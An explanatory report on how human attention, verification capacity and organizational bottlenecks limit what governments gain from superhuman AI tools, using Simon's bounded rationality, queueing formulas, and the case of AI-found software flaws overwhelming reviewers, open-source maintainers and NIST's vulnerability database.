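# Organizational limits on governments that direct superhuman AI tools

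## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

A government that uses very capable AI systems still has to work through its own people and offices. Officials read what the systems produce, check it, agree on it with other agencies and act on it, all of which takes time and attention. The question is whether a state could have a great many AI systems, each better than any person at its one job, and still achieve only what the people directing them can take in and carry out. This question is mainly about organizations, and much of the theory behind it goes back to the 1940s and 1950s, when Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, tried to explain how people with limited time and knowledge manage to run large organizations.

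In this report, a *superhuman tool* is an AI system that outperforms the best people at one bounded task, in quality or volume, and acts only on the tasks people give it. For example, a system that translates no better than a good translator counts as superhuman if it can translate a ministry's archive overnight. The definition excludes systems that choose their own aims or run an agency by themselves. If such a system were in charge, officials' limits would matter much less. A *tool portfolio* is all the superhuman tools that one government can use.

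### Many bounded services, with people choosing

These definitions borrow their picture of advanced AI from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, whereas earlier studies of superintelligence had typically imagined a single machine pursuing its own goals. Each service performs a task and delivers a bounded result, in a bounded time, with bounded resources. His standard example is a translation system, which could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text. Enough of these services, including some that develop new services, could together do whatever a single general machine could do. He called the collection "comprehensive AI services".

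A tool portfolio is a more modest thing. Drexler's model has room for services that coordinate other services, and in the limit it automates every human task. The portfolio keeps officials in three places: they choose the task, judge the result and act on it. (Developers have since put much of their effort into large general models, which users then turn to narrow jobs. That makes little difference here, since the definition bounds the task and not the software.)

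Drexler thought officials would keep their roles, at least at the top, even if the machines were much better. Where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, he expected competition to shift control to AI systems. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are usually less urgent, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. Even in a hurry, he argued, a leader could scan the options and quickly choose one by instinct.

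Drexler's argument is a good short answer to anyone who thinks human direction must slow AI down a lot. It describes a decision maker choosing among options, but leaves out how many such choices that person faces in a day and how many other offices have to agree before a choice takes effect. Drexler did see part of this problem. In a passage on biomedical research, he called human attention scarce and suggested that models of what people care about could direct it to the proposals that need it most.

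### Why people settle for good enough

Simon's interest in the subject began with a dispute about playgrounds. In 1934 and 1935 he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims, and neither seemed to want the other's territory, but they argued constantly about how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. The textbook economic method was to compare what the last dollar bought in each use and move money until the two were equal. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that they couldn't do this because nobody could measure what either dollar bought. The two men also meant different things by a playground, since one saw a green space in a grey city and the other saw a place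 where children played with adult guidance.

A superhuman tool could have given Milwaukee better forecasts of upkeep costs and attendance, but somebody would still have had to tell it how to weigh a playground's two purposes before it could choose between them.

*Bounded rationality* is Simon's name for the general condition: people decide with limited knowledge, time and computing ability, and so settle for options that are good enough. He gave the idea a formal shape in 1955. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, began from what the standard theory asks of a decision maker. Let A be the set of possible actions, S the set of outcomes, V(s) the value of an outcome s, and Pₐ(s) the probability of that outcome if one takes action a. In the version that deals with probabilities, the fully rational person works out

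expected value of a = Σ V(s) × Pₐ(s), summed over the outcomes that a might have,

for every action in A, and picks the action with the highest total. That person therefore has to know every option, foresee every consequence, attach a probability to each, and put all of them on one scale of value. Simon found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do these sums, or could.

Simon's alternative removes most of the arithmetic. V(s) takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The decision maker identifies satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all among them, and stops searching on finding one. Simon called this *satisficing*. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The man would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but buyers may come one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse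 each offer before he sees the next. People also raise their threshold when good options are plentiful and lower it when they are not.

Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, looking sixteen moves ahead, eight for each player. The rules allowed about 10²⁴ continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. Two positions and a rough estimate don't prove much about government, and the 1955 paper openly relies on common experience where experiments were missing. By 1978 he could cite field studies of how firms made decisions, though he complained that there were too few of them, because they were expensive and companies were reluctant to let researchers watch.

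In his notation, a tool portfolio can add actions to A that nobody had thought of, and it can make the probabilities more precise. The 1955 model also includes the smaller set of actions that the decision maker actually considers. An official who has time to weigh five options will weigh only five, however many the tools offer, though they may be much better options, as Drexler points out. The values in V still come from the official, and values were the source of the trouble in Milwaukee.

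### Organizations as processors of information

Simon thought that organizations exist to get around the limits of individual people. In his Nobel lecture he described the institutions of production and government as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". They do this partly by dividing a decision among specialists and connecting their work through lines of communication and authority. They also replace broad aims with subgoals that people can observe and measure. Simon had argued in his first book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947), in a passage that Simonsen reproduces, that without limits to human rationality, administrative theory would be "barren", because it would contain only the instruction to pick the best available alternative.

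March and Simon (1958) turned this into a general account in *Organizations*. Its chapter on "Cognitive Limits on Rationality" starts with the routines people follow at work, then covers the division of work and communication, and ends with the structure of the whole organization. According to *The Challenges of March and Simon's Organizations* (Bromiley, Koumakhov and colleagues, 2019), many management scholars treat the 1958 book as the foundation of the information-processing approach, which studies what information comes into an organization, who handles it, and what decisions come out.

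Two of the mechanisms, hierarchy and the division of labour, matter most for an agency with AI tools. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes both as ways of rationing attention, a resource that Simon thought information uses up. In a hierarchy, senior people make broad decisions first, and those decisions narrow what junior people have to think about. The division of labour gives each person a task small enough to attend to properly, but it can also lead people to see a problem in terms of their own specialty. When Dearborn and Simon gave executives the same business case in a 1958 study, sales and accounting people mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing people saw a problem of internal organization. Giving each specialized office its own specialized AI tool could easily reproduce that pattern.

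*60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) counts more than 29,000 citations of the 1950s book, but also reports complaints that it is too general and that some of its propositions are obvious, and finds that later scholars drew on it selectively. A review of the research that followed, *Organizational Structure, Information Processing, and Decision Making*, calls the field extremely diverse and fragmented. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying where bottlenecks may form in an organization than for predicting how severe they will be. Others have based practical advice on it, notably Jay Galbraith in *Organization Design*, which relates the form of an organization to the uncertainty of its tasks.

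March and Simon held that organizations could not have a stable structure without limits on human rationality. If governments have layers and departments because people can only think through so much, then automating some of the thinking might let a government drop some layers. *Beyond Information-Processing Capacity* (2026), a conceptual preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes how much information an organization can process from how it divides the processing between people and machines. On this account, new technology widens the range of workable divisions without determining which one an organization adopts. An agency might buy tools that write recommendations and leave all the checking to its staff, or it might automate some of the checking too.

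### From output to action

Between a tool's output and anything happening in the world there are usually six steps:

1. A tool produces the output, say a recommendation to inspect a bridge.
2. Staff or software sort it: urgent or not, whose business it is, whether it duplicates something already in hand.
3. An analyst checks whether it is correct and fit to act on. This is *verification*.
4. An official with the authority to do so decides for or against it.
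5. Other offices clear it, if the action needs their money, their legal approval or their consent.
6. People, or machines under their orders, carry it out.

Cases skip steps and go back to earlier ones, and a small matter may pass through one pair of hands from start to finish. But suppose for a moment that every output has to take all six in turn, and that step i can handle cᵢ outputs a day. Then

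completed actions per day ≤ min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆).

Superhuman tools directly and greatly increase c₁, but once c₁ is no longer the smallest number, raising it further does not increase the total. The supposition is the weak point in this reasoning, because an official can make one rule that covers a hundred similar cases, or let routine cases go ahead without a separate decision, and then the formula no longer holds in that form.

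An invented agency can illustrate these steps with numbers. It has 10 tools, which together produce 1,000 recommendations a day, and 100 analysts who each work 8 hours, for a total of 800 analyst-hours a day. If the analysts did nothing else and divided their time evenly, each recommendation would get 48 minutes. Above them, a senior committee can decide 10 matters a day, or one for every hundred recommendations. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The conclusions depend on further assumptions, such as how long a proper check takes and which recommendations need the committee.

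### Three things that "cap" can mean

People who say that human direction limits what AI tools can do for a state may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence.

The strongest is a fixed ceiling, meaning that results stop rising at some level for as long as people direct the tools, however many tools the government adds and however long it has to adjust. To establish such a ceiling in the invented agency, one would have to show that the committee could never decide 20 matters a day, never delegate, and never be split into two committees, not just that it decides 10 a day now.

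A weaker claim is that results keep rising as the tools improve, but later or less steeply than the tools alone would allow, because the agency needs time to hire, retrain and reorganize. Simon's lecture gives a small example of better calculation improving practice. Formal methods for deciding when to reorder stock, and how much, seem to have cut the average inventories of American firms significantly once they had spread from firm to firm.

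The third claim compares a state with its rivals. A state may do much better with its tools than without them and still lose ground to a rival that acts faster with similar tools. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions matters here because a slow committee does far more harm in a missile exchange than in planning a railway. The rival's organization also matters, because if every competing government has the same slow committee, they all forgo some benefit but none falls behind because of it.

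A snapshot of an overloaded office fits all three readings equally well. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened after the office had time to reorganize and how its competitors were doing meanwhile.

How much the agency loses from the committee's limit of 10 decisions a day depends on how the possible benefit is spread across the 1,000 recommendations. Suppose good sorting puts the 10 best in front of the committee and nothing else goes ahead. The agency loses 99 percent of the day's possible benefit if the benefit is spread evenly, but little if those 10 carry most of it.

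## When outputs arrive faster than officials can read them

The committee in the invented agency decides 10 matters a day, while the tools below it produce 1,000. Simon discussed this kind of mismatch in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it.

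Much of the burden of information therefore falls on the reader rather than on whoever produced it. Simon concluded that a new computer or a new office reduces the load on the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it passes on. A tool that reads 10,000 letters and picks out the nine that need a minister's reply meets this condition, but it wouldn't if it wrote a page of analysis on every letter, however good the analysis was. One of Simon's examples was the US State Department, whose teletype machines couldn't keep up with incoming messages during crises. The department's remedy was faster printers, though the officers who had to read the messages couldn't read any faster.

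The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner looked for the same scarcity in whole governments. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argued that a government handles most subjects in parallel, through specialised committees and departments, while its top leaders can take up only a few at a time. Warnings about a neglected problem can therefore accumulate for years with little response. When the problem finally reaches those leaders, the response tends to be large and sudden.

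Jones and Baumgartner's best evidence is a long run of American federal budgets. If a government adjusted its spending steadily in response to many separate signals, the yearly percentage changes across programmes would roughly form a bell curve. Instead, they found a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes, with too few moderate changes and far more huge jumps than a bell curve would have. Budgets don't measure attention alone, because the pattern also comes partly from rules that require several bodies to agree, which hold change back until the pressure is great. Even so, a tool that improves the warnings about a neglected problem may change nothing until somebody senior takes up the subject.

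### How a backlog grows

Neither theory gives the length of a delay. For that there is a standard formula from the mathematics of waiting lines. Suppose that matters reach the committee at random moments, λ of them a day on average. The committee takes them one at a time in order of arrival and can decide μ a day on average, some quickly and some slowly. The average time W between a matter's arrival and its decision is then

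W = 1 / (μ − λ).

The derivation is short. Let L be the average number of matters that a new arrival finds ahead of it. Each of those takes 1/μ days on average, and so does the newcomer, which makes W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number of matters in the system also equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays, so L = λW, a result known as Little's law. Putting the second equation into the first gives the formula. (The shortcut treats a half-finished matter as if it still needed the full average time. That is exactly right when decision times follow an exponential distribution, the usual textbook assumption.)

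The committee's μ is 10, so the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Matters in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 11 | no stable average | grows by about 1 a day, without end |

If the committee can decide an average of 10 matters a day, an increase in arrivals from 9 a day to 9.9 adds a tenth to its work but raises the average delay from 1 day to 10. The committee has the capacity for all 9.9, but it sometimes runs out of matters to decide, and it can't save that idle time for when it is busy. The closer arrivals come to capacity, the less spare time it has to clear a backlog. If every matter took exactly the same time to decide, the average delay at 9 arrivals a day would fall from 1 day to 0.55. At 11 arrivals a day, the backlog would keep growing even then. After 200 working days, about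 200 matters would be waiting, and a new one would take about 20 days to reach the front.

Hiring more analysts doesn't by itself relieve this committee, because they work one step before it. If the present analysts send up 9 sound recommendations a day and the agency doubles their number, the committee may face 18 a day. Recommendations that used to wait one day would then join a backlog growing by 8 a day. Simon's rule applies to people too, so more analysts help only when they reduce the committee's work. They might merge duplicates, reject weak cases, settle small ones themselves, or prepare files so that the committee can decide each in half the time.

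The formula assumes that matters keep arriving however long the queue gets, and that the committee takes them in order. Before long, real organizations usually turn work away, reorder it or pass it to someone else. The fullest public record of this comes from computer security.

### Software flaws found by AI

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in software. The partners searched their own products, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Many of these projects depend on a handful of volunteer maintainers. Glasswing is not government work, but the model is superhuman at least in the volume of its output, and people still choose the targets, check the results and repair the code.

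According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, progress on security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws. Within weeks, it depended on how quickly they could check, report and repair them. Some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design the repairs.

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers, who release a patch if they agree. Some projects ask for everything at once, and their reports skip the outside check. Anthropic (2026) publishes the count at each stage on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, preserves part of the May edition, and *Most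 of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) contains other counts from it. The percentages below are ratios of the dashboard's counts.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
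| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 (70.7% of reports) | 3,225 (63.4%) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

The later steps sped up. Patches rose from 0.4 percent to 1.7 percent of candidates, and the share of candidates that had been reviewed doubled between May and November. The number of unreviewed candidates still grew, from 21,119 to 31,590.

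The backlog barely grew over the summer, then grew quickly from late August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) puts the number of reviewed findings on 26 August at 5,008. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical audit by a company that sells data on software flaws, puts the total number of candidates at about that date at 26,153. Over the summer, then, the model added 3,134 candidates and the firms reviewed 3,108, about 32 a day each. From late August to 2 November, the model added 11,813, or 174 a day, while the firms reviewed 1,368, or 20 a day. At that pace, the firms would need more than four years to review the existing backlog, even if the model found nothing more.

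These rates come from three snapshots and don't show why reviewing slowed. They also count reports that went straight to maintainers as unreviewed, though the firms may never have been meant to see them. Excluding all of those reports still leaves about 28,000 unreviewed. But the rates do illustrate how quickly a balanced line can become unbalanced when a machine produces the work. Hiring enough skilled reviewers to keep up with 174 findings a day takes months at best, and output can jump again before they are hired.

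Having the model sort its findings by importance would only partly ease the problem, because it often rates them too high. By May, people had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical, the two top grades. Anthropic reported that 90.6 percent of them were real flaws, but only 62.4 percent deserved either grade. A reviewer who works from the top of the model's list will therefore spend more than a third of the time on findings that belong further down.

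By October Anthropic was describing itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On 8 October the company opened OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and sends them the results before any person has checked them. This reduces Anthropic's backlog by shifting the checking to maintainers. Whether that is an improvement depends on who can check faster. Maintainers know their own code better than any outside firm, but there are few of them and they have other work to do.

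### How bad the record is

VulnCheck calls the project a "staggering failure", based mainly on the ledger, Anthropic's public register of individual findings. On 2 November only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries had the status "fixed", 15 more than in VulnCheck's September audit, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The worldwide public catalogue had listed 93,450 flaws in 2026 by the time of the audit. VulnCheck could attribute 442 of them, about half a percent, to Anthropic, and knew of only two that attackers had used.

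Some of this reading doesn't hold up. Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *Glasswing*, compared the audit with the dashboard and noted that Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws, of which 217 have the ledger status "fixed". Anthropic usually withholds details for about 45 days after a patch, which may account for part of the gap. VulnCheck also describes the 7,349 entries as public, but many show only a coded fingerprint of the finding. As Coopersmith noted in May, "disclosed" on the dashboard means that Anthropic has told the maintainers.

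The ledger includes 1,654 duplicates, which make up 22.5 percent of it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and it puts flaws that were already known among the withdrawn entries. The duplicates are therefore evidence that the tool reports the same flaw repeatedly, although VulnCheck takes them as a sign that findings sit so long that outsiders discover and repair the same flaws first. Repeated reports are arguably worse for the person who has to read them. Anthropic had counted enough duplicates as separate reports that, after it removed them, three of its November totals were lower than October's.

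The 94.2 percent rate of real flaws covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, about one in six, so it can't support a claim about the other 31,590. It also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to repair.

Then there is the matter of time. Security researchers by convention give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw, so in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them, Anthropic could reasonably say that it was early and that many more patches would soon land. By November the excuse had worn thin. Every report sent by 22 May was then at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that first batch of 1,596 reports, they would have dealt with 39 percent of it. (The true share could be a little higher if some of those reports were among the duplicates that Anthropic later removed.)

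Outsiders cannot count the flaws that the partners repair in their own products, because the partners don't report them to any ledger. Cornelißen also mentions this, along with VulnCheck's commercial interest in the subject. The two exploited flaws are weak evidence either way, because few flaws would turn up in attacks whether defenders had repaired the dangerous ones before anyone could use them or the flaws had never been dangerous.

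Press reports have added errors. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that "almost 13%" of 5,276 valid ledger entries had gone to maintainers, but the number it gives, 4,866, is 92 percent of them. The mistake probably arose because 4,866 is 13 percent of all 37,966 candidates. The magazine also put the fixed share of all candidates at under 0.5 percent, but 217 out of 37,966 is 0.57 percent. Help Net Security wrote that Anthropic had pointed the model at 281 projects, but that was the number of projects that had received reports.

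These corrections make the criticism weaker than VulnCheck's headline, but it is still substantial. After seven months, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and people outside Anthropic had never looked at most of the candidates.

### What the maintainers did

One project that received these reports is curl, a small program for transferring data that is used in a great deal of other software. Its maintainers joined OSS Scanner in late October and on 5 November received a single message reporting 45 security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on his site daniel.haxx.se. The team confirmed 5 of the 45 as security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 had the problem backwards, so the proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

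So the outputs were mostly correct and mostly unimportant. Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, but that the present problem, "high volume, high quality", is much harder to deal with. A nonsense report takes a minute to close, but someone has to read and assess a true report of a trivial fault, and often repair the fault. He also complains that the reports are far too long, running to hundreds of lines whatever the fault. In Simon's terms, they consume more attention than their content deserves. At the time of writing, his team had not dealt with 11 of the 45.

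Curl receives similar reports from all over the world, not just from Anthropic, and Stenberg describes its maintainers as strained and overloaded. They accepted no security reports in July 2026. They used the break to rest and return to neglected work, then cleared the ordinary requests that had built up. From 26 October they handled all but the most serious flaws in public, hoping outsiders would help assess them. This may spread the work over more people, though Stenberg admits it doesn't reduce the work per report.

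The same tool found one of the worst flaws in curl in years. A report on 15 September showed that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six and released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. An obviously important output still got through despite the overload. The overload mostly displaced the maintainers' other work, such as new features and documentation, which doesn't appear in any count of patched flaws.

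### What a government office did

The closest thing to an agency in this story is the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It starts from the public catalogue mentioned above, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known flaw a number. NIST's analysts then "enrich" entries with what security teams need to act on them, such as a severity score and a list of the affected products. The database copies in new entries automatically in less than an hour, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age*, but they aren't enriched until an analyst gets to them.

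NIST had been struggling since at least early 2024. It said in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* that submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reported that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

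On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up the goal of analysing every software flaw, though it still lists them all. Its analysts now give priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical kinds of software such as operating systems and web browsers. The rest get the label "Not Scheduled", and anyone who needs one analysed can ask by email. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organization that registered the flaw has supplied one.

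It seems to have had little choice but to be selective. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the catalogue between January and 9 November 2026, about 300 a day. At the 115 a day they managed in 2025, their best year, the analysts would have enriched some 36,000 of them, or 39 percent. Enriching them all would have required about two and a half times that pace.

AI is not to blame for most of this. The growth began years before models could find flaws in such numbers, and the 442 entries that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic are a tiny share of the total. Others use AI too, and Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved it to some extent. Still, the database is better evidence of how an office responds to overload than of how AI affects its work.

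This office first worked harder, then abruptly narrowed its job. Two years of strain followed by a sudden rule change look a lot like the pattern Jones and Baumgartner describe, though one case can't confirm a theory about governments. Under the new rule, security teams that relied on NIST's analysis must now do their own for many entries or go without, and some organizations that register flaws don't supply what NIST leaves out. The curl project, for example, registers its own flaws but refuses on principle to score them numerically.

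NIST has since asked whether AI could help on the receiving side. In August 2026, it asked the public where automation could relieve bottlenecks, which tasks people should keep, and what safeguards could prevent erroneous repairs written by AI (covered in Poireault 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek), proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole system around the catalogue. A better tool at NIST would raise the capacity of one step, but whether people then repaired more flaws would depend on the steps after it.

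### Firms that repair their own code

Repairs went faster when the people who found the flaws and the people who fixed them worked for the same employer. Anthropic reported in May that Microsoft expected its batches of new patches to keep growing for some time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with over five times as many patches as usual. Business customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, while open-source maintainers were still working through their first hundred. Anthropic attributes the difference to these firms fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually have to go through outside reports and volunteers.

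Anthropic sells the tools in question, and patch counts can't show that Microsoft is keeping up without a count of the flaws still waiting. The explanation is still plausible, and Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser helps to separate its parts. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Firefox is open source, so openness can't be what slows the others down. Mozilla has paid engineers and the authority to assign them.

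Cornelißen runs his own scanning effort, which has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and he says that maintainers have repaired 80 percent of them. That is 8 findings per project, about the same as the 7.5 that Anthropic had reported by November. He credits the difference in repair rates to his team confirming every finding and attaching a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. The figures are his own and the sample is tiny. If he is right, though, maintainers repair a larger share of reports when the reports come more slowly and are better prepared, but his team can't produce many this way.

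Faster repair can also cause problems. A patch does nothing until someone installs it, so each extra fix from a large vendor gives the staff who run the machines more work, and they have to test it or risk installing it untested. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security firm, went out to customers everywhere at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The curl team wanted to avoid creating new mistakes through haste, so in September it brought its release forward by only two weeks, despite the serious flaw.

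### What carries over to agencies

An agency is more like Microsoft than curl because it pays its staff, can move them to wherever the backlog is, and can pay for more of their time. The strain on volunteers, who fit this work around jobs and families, is therefore weak evidence of how a ministry would cope. NIST's experience is better evidence because its analysts are paid. It still fell behind after raising their output by 45 percent, though nobody tested whether it would have kept up with three times the staff.

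In other respects an agency is worse off. The curl maintainers could stop accepting reports for a month because no law obliges them to repair anything, but an office that decides benefit claims or asylum cases usually can't do that. Software flaws are also unusually easy to check, because a good report contains a small program that triggers the fault. Few recommendations about bridges or taxes come with such a test, so each check could well take longer than in the Glasswing figures. Finally, the open-source work was spread across 680 projects by November, so one overloaded team doesn't delay the others, whereas a single overloaded committee at the top of an agency delays everyone.

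An official can sometimes settle a thousand similar recommendations with one rule, whereas each software flaw generally needs its own repair. For example, a minister might order inspections of every bridge of a certain design. How many recommendations one rule can settle depends on how similar the cases are.

The agency can also limit how much its own tools send to officials. If the committee can handle 9 matters a day, managers can tell the tools to send up only the best 9, as long as someone or something can identify them. The agency can't limit what comes from outside in the same way. Companies and citizens can use AI to write applications, appeals and comments on draft rules. An office that must by law consider each of these can't ask the senders to slow down, as some maintainers asked Anthropic to do.

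## Checking work that no official could have done

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language that computers can read. Like a software flaw that comes with a program to trigger it, it is easy to check. Even when no living mathematician could have found the proof, a small program can check each step, and running the program takes no exceptional talent.

Most of what a government wants from its tools is harder to check. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's harvest until the harvest comes in, and by then the ministry has already decided how much grain to import. A diplomatic strategy may never get a clear test, because the ministry can't see what would have happened under a different one. Experts can look for factual errors and debate the reasoning, but that can take days, and it works only as far as they can follow the argument. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some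 Simple Economics of AGI*, think ease of checking explains which AI products caught on first. A person can judge a chat reply, an image or a short piece of code in seconds.

Weaker judges still have reason to check a stronger one, because a tool can beat the best people at a task and still make mistakes. If the best analysts are right 85 percent of the time and the tool 95 percent, about 500 of every 10,000 outputs from the tool will still be wrong. A tool can also give an excellent answer to the wrong question. Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* describes an American health care algorithm that chose patients for extra care by using the cost of their treatment as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underrated Black patients' needs, and better predictions of cost would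 not have helped. Similarly, a program that checks a formal proof confirms that the proof establishes the statement the program was given, but a person has to make sure that it is the statement people wanted proved.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the agency acts on a wrong one, d the chance that a check catches the error, and c the cost of the check. If nobody checks, the expected loss is pL. If somebody does, the agency pays c and still suffers the errors that slip through, so its expected loss is c + p(1 − d)L. The check is worth making when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

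p × d × L > c.

Suppose that one in 100 of a tool's recommendations to inspect a bridge is wrong, that acting on a wrong one wastes $20,000, and that a 48-minute check catches 60 percent of errors. The check then saves $120 on average and costs $60 if an analyst's time costs $75 an hour, so it is worth doing. If the tool becomes ten times more reliable, the saving falls to $12 and the agency should stop checking. But if the tool is used to identify which bridges are safe to leave open, and a mistake could cost $50 million, the check saves $30,000 on average even with the more reliable tool. As tools improve, checking for cheap mistakes stops being worthwhile long before checking for expensive ones does, and officials who trust a better tool may well use it for decisions where mistakes cost more.

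If the invented agency's tools produced 10,000 outputs a day instead of 1,000, the analysts would have 4.8 minutes for each instead of 48, and d would fall because nobody can follow a complicated argument in that time. If a brief look at every output caught 3 percent of the day's errors, the analysts would do better to check a random 1,000 outputs fully and ignore the rest, which would catch 6 percent. Looking briefly at everything is better only if a brief look catches more than a tenth of the errors that a full check catches.

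Choosing the 1,000 outputs with the largest p × d × L would be better still, but somebody has to estimate those numbers, and the tool's own estimates can be wrong, as they were in Project Glasswing. Once every analyst is busy, c becomes the value of the most valuable check an analyst has to skip to check one output, rather than the analyst's wages.

The rule leaves out the possibility that the checker rejects a sound output. If f is the chance of that and B is the benefit lost, the condition becomes

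p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

Nearly every output of a very good tool is sound, so even a small f is expensive. In the first bridge example, if checkers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound recommendations and each rejected recommendation was worth $2,000, the check costs another $99 on average and is no longer worth doing. The experiments below suggest that the real rate of wrongful rejection is higher than 5 percent.

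### Two theories of scarce checking

Two papers from 2026 carry this reasoning to whole economies and organizations. Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of automating keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying falls much more slowly, if at all, because people have only so many hours and build up experience at their own pace. This gives four kinds of work:

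| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

The authors expect the runaway zone to grow, and they think society's capacity to verify AI output will limit how much value people get from AI. They also expect firms to use unverified output anyway, because a firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the losses. The supply of checkers may also shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so if machines take over that work, fewer people will learn it well enough to check it. If a ministry stops asking young analysts to draft forecasts, then in fifteen years it could lack people who can check them.

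This is a theoretical model, and its central assumption is debatable. Proof checkers can also sharply reduce the effort of verifying, at least for some work, and the paper itself recommends investing heavily in better means of verification. It also concerns AI agents that act with broad freedom. In a tool portfolio, people set each task and act on each result, which gives them more chances to stop a mistake, though each chance takes time.

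*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) examines what happens when decisions come up for approval faster than a reviewer can properly verify them. As the rate rises, the time for each decision shrinks, and at some multiple of the rate the reviewer can handle, it is too short to work out why a decision is sound. People still sign, because the procedure requires a signature, but they rely on indicators such as a row of passed automated tests. The paper calls this ritual review. The result is a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority to approve the decision and the capacity to understand it. An auditor couldn't detect the vacuum from the files, because a careful approval and an empty one leave the same record.

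They add that more automated tests can make this worse. Test results are quicker to read than the work, so a reviewer with no time to spare reads only the results.

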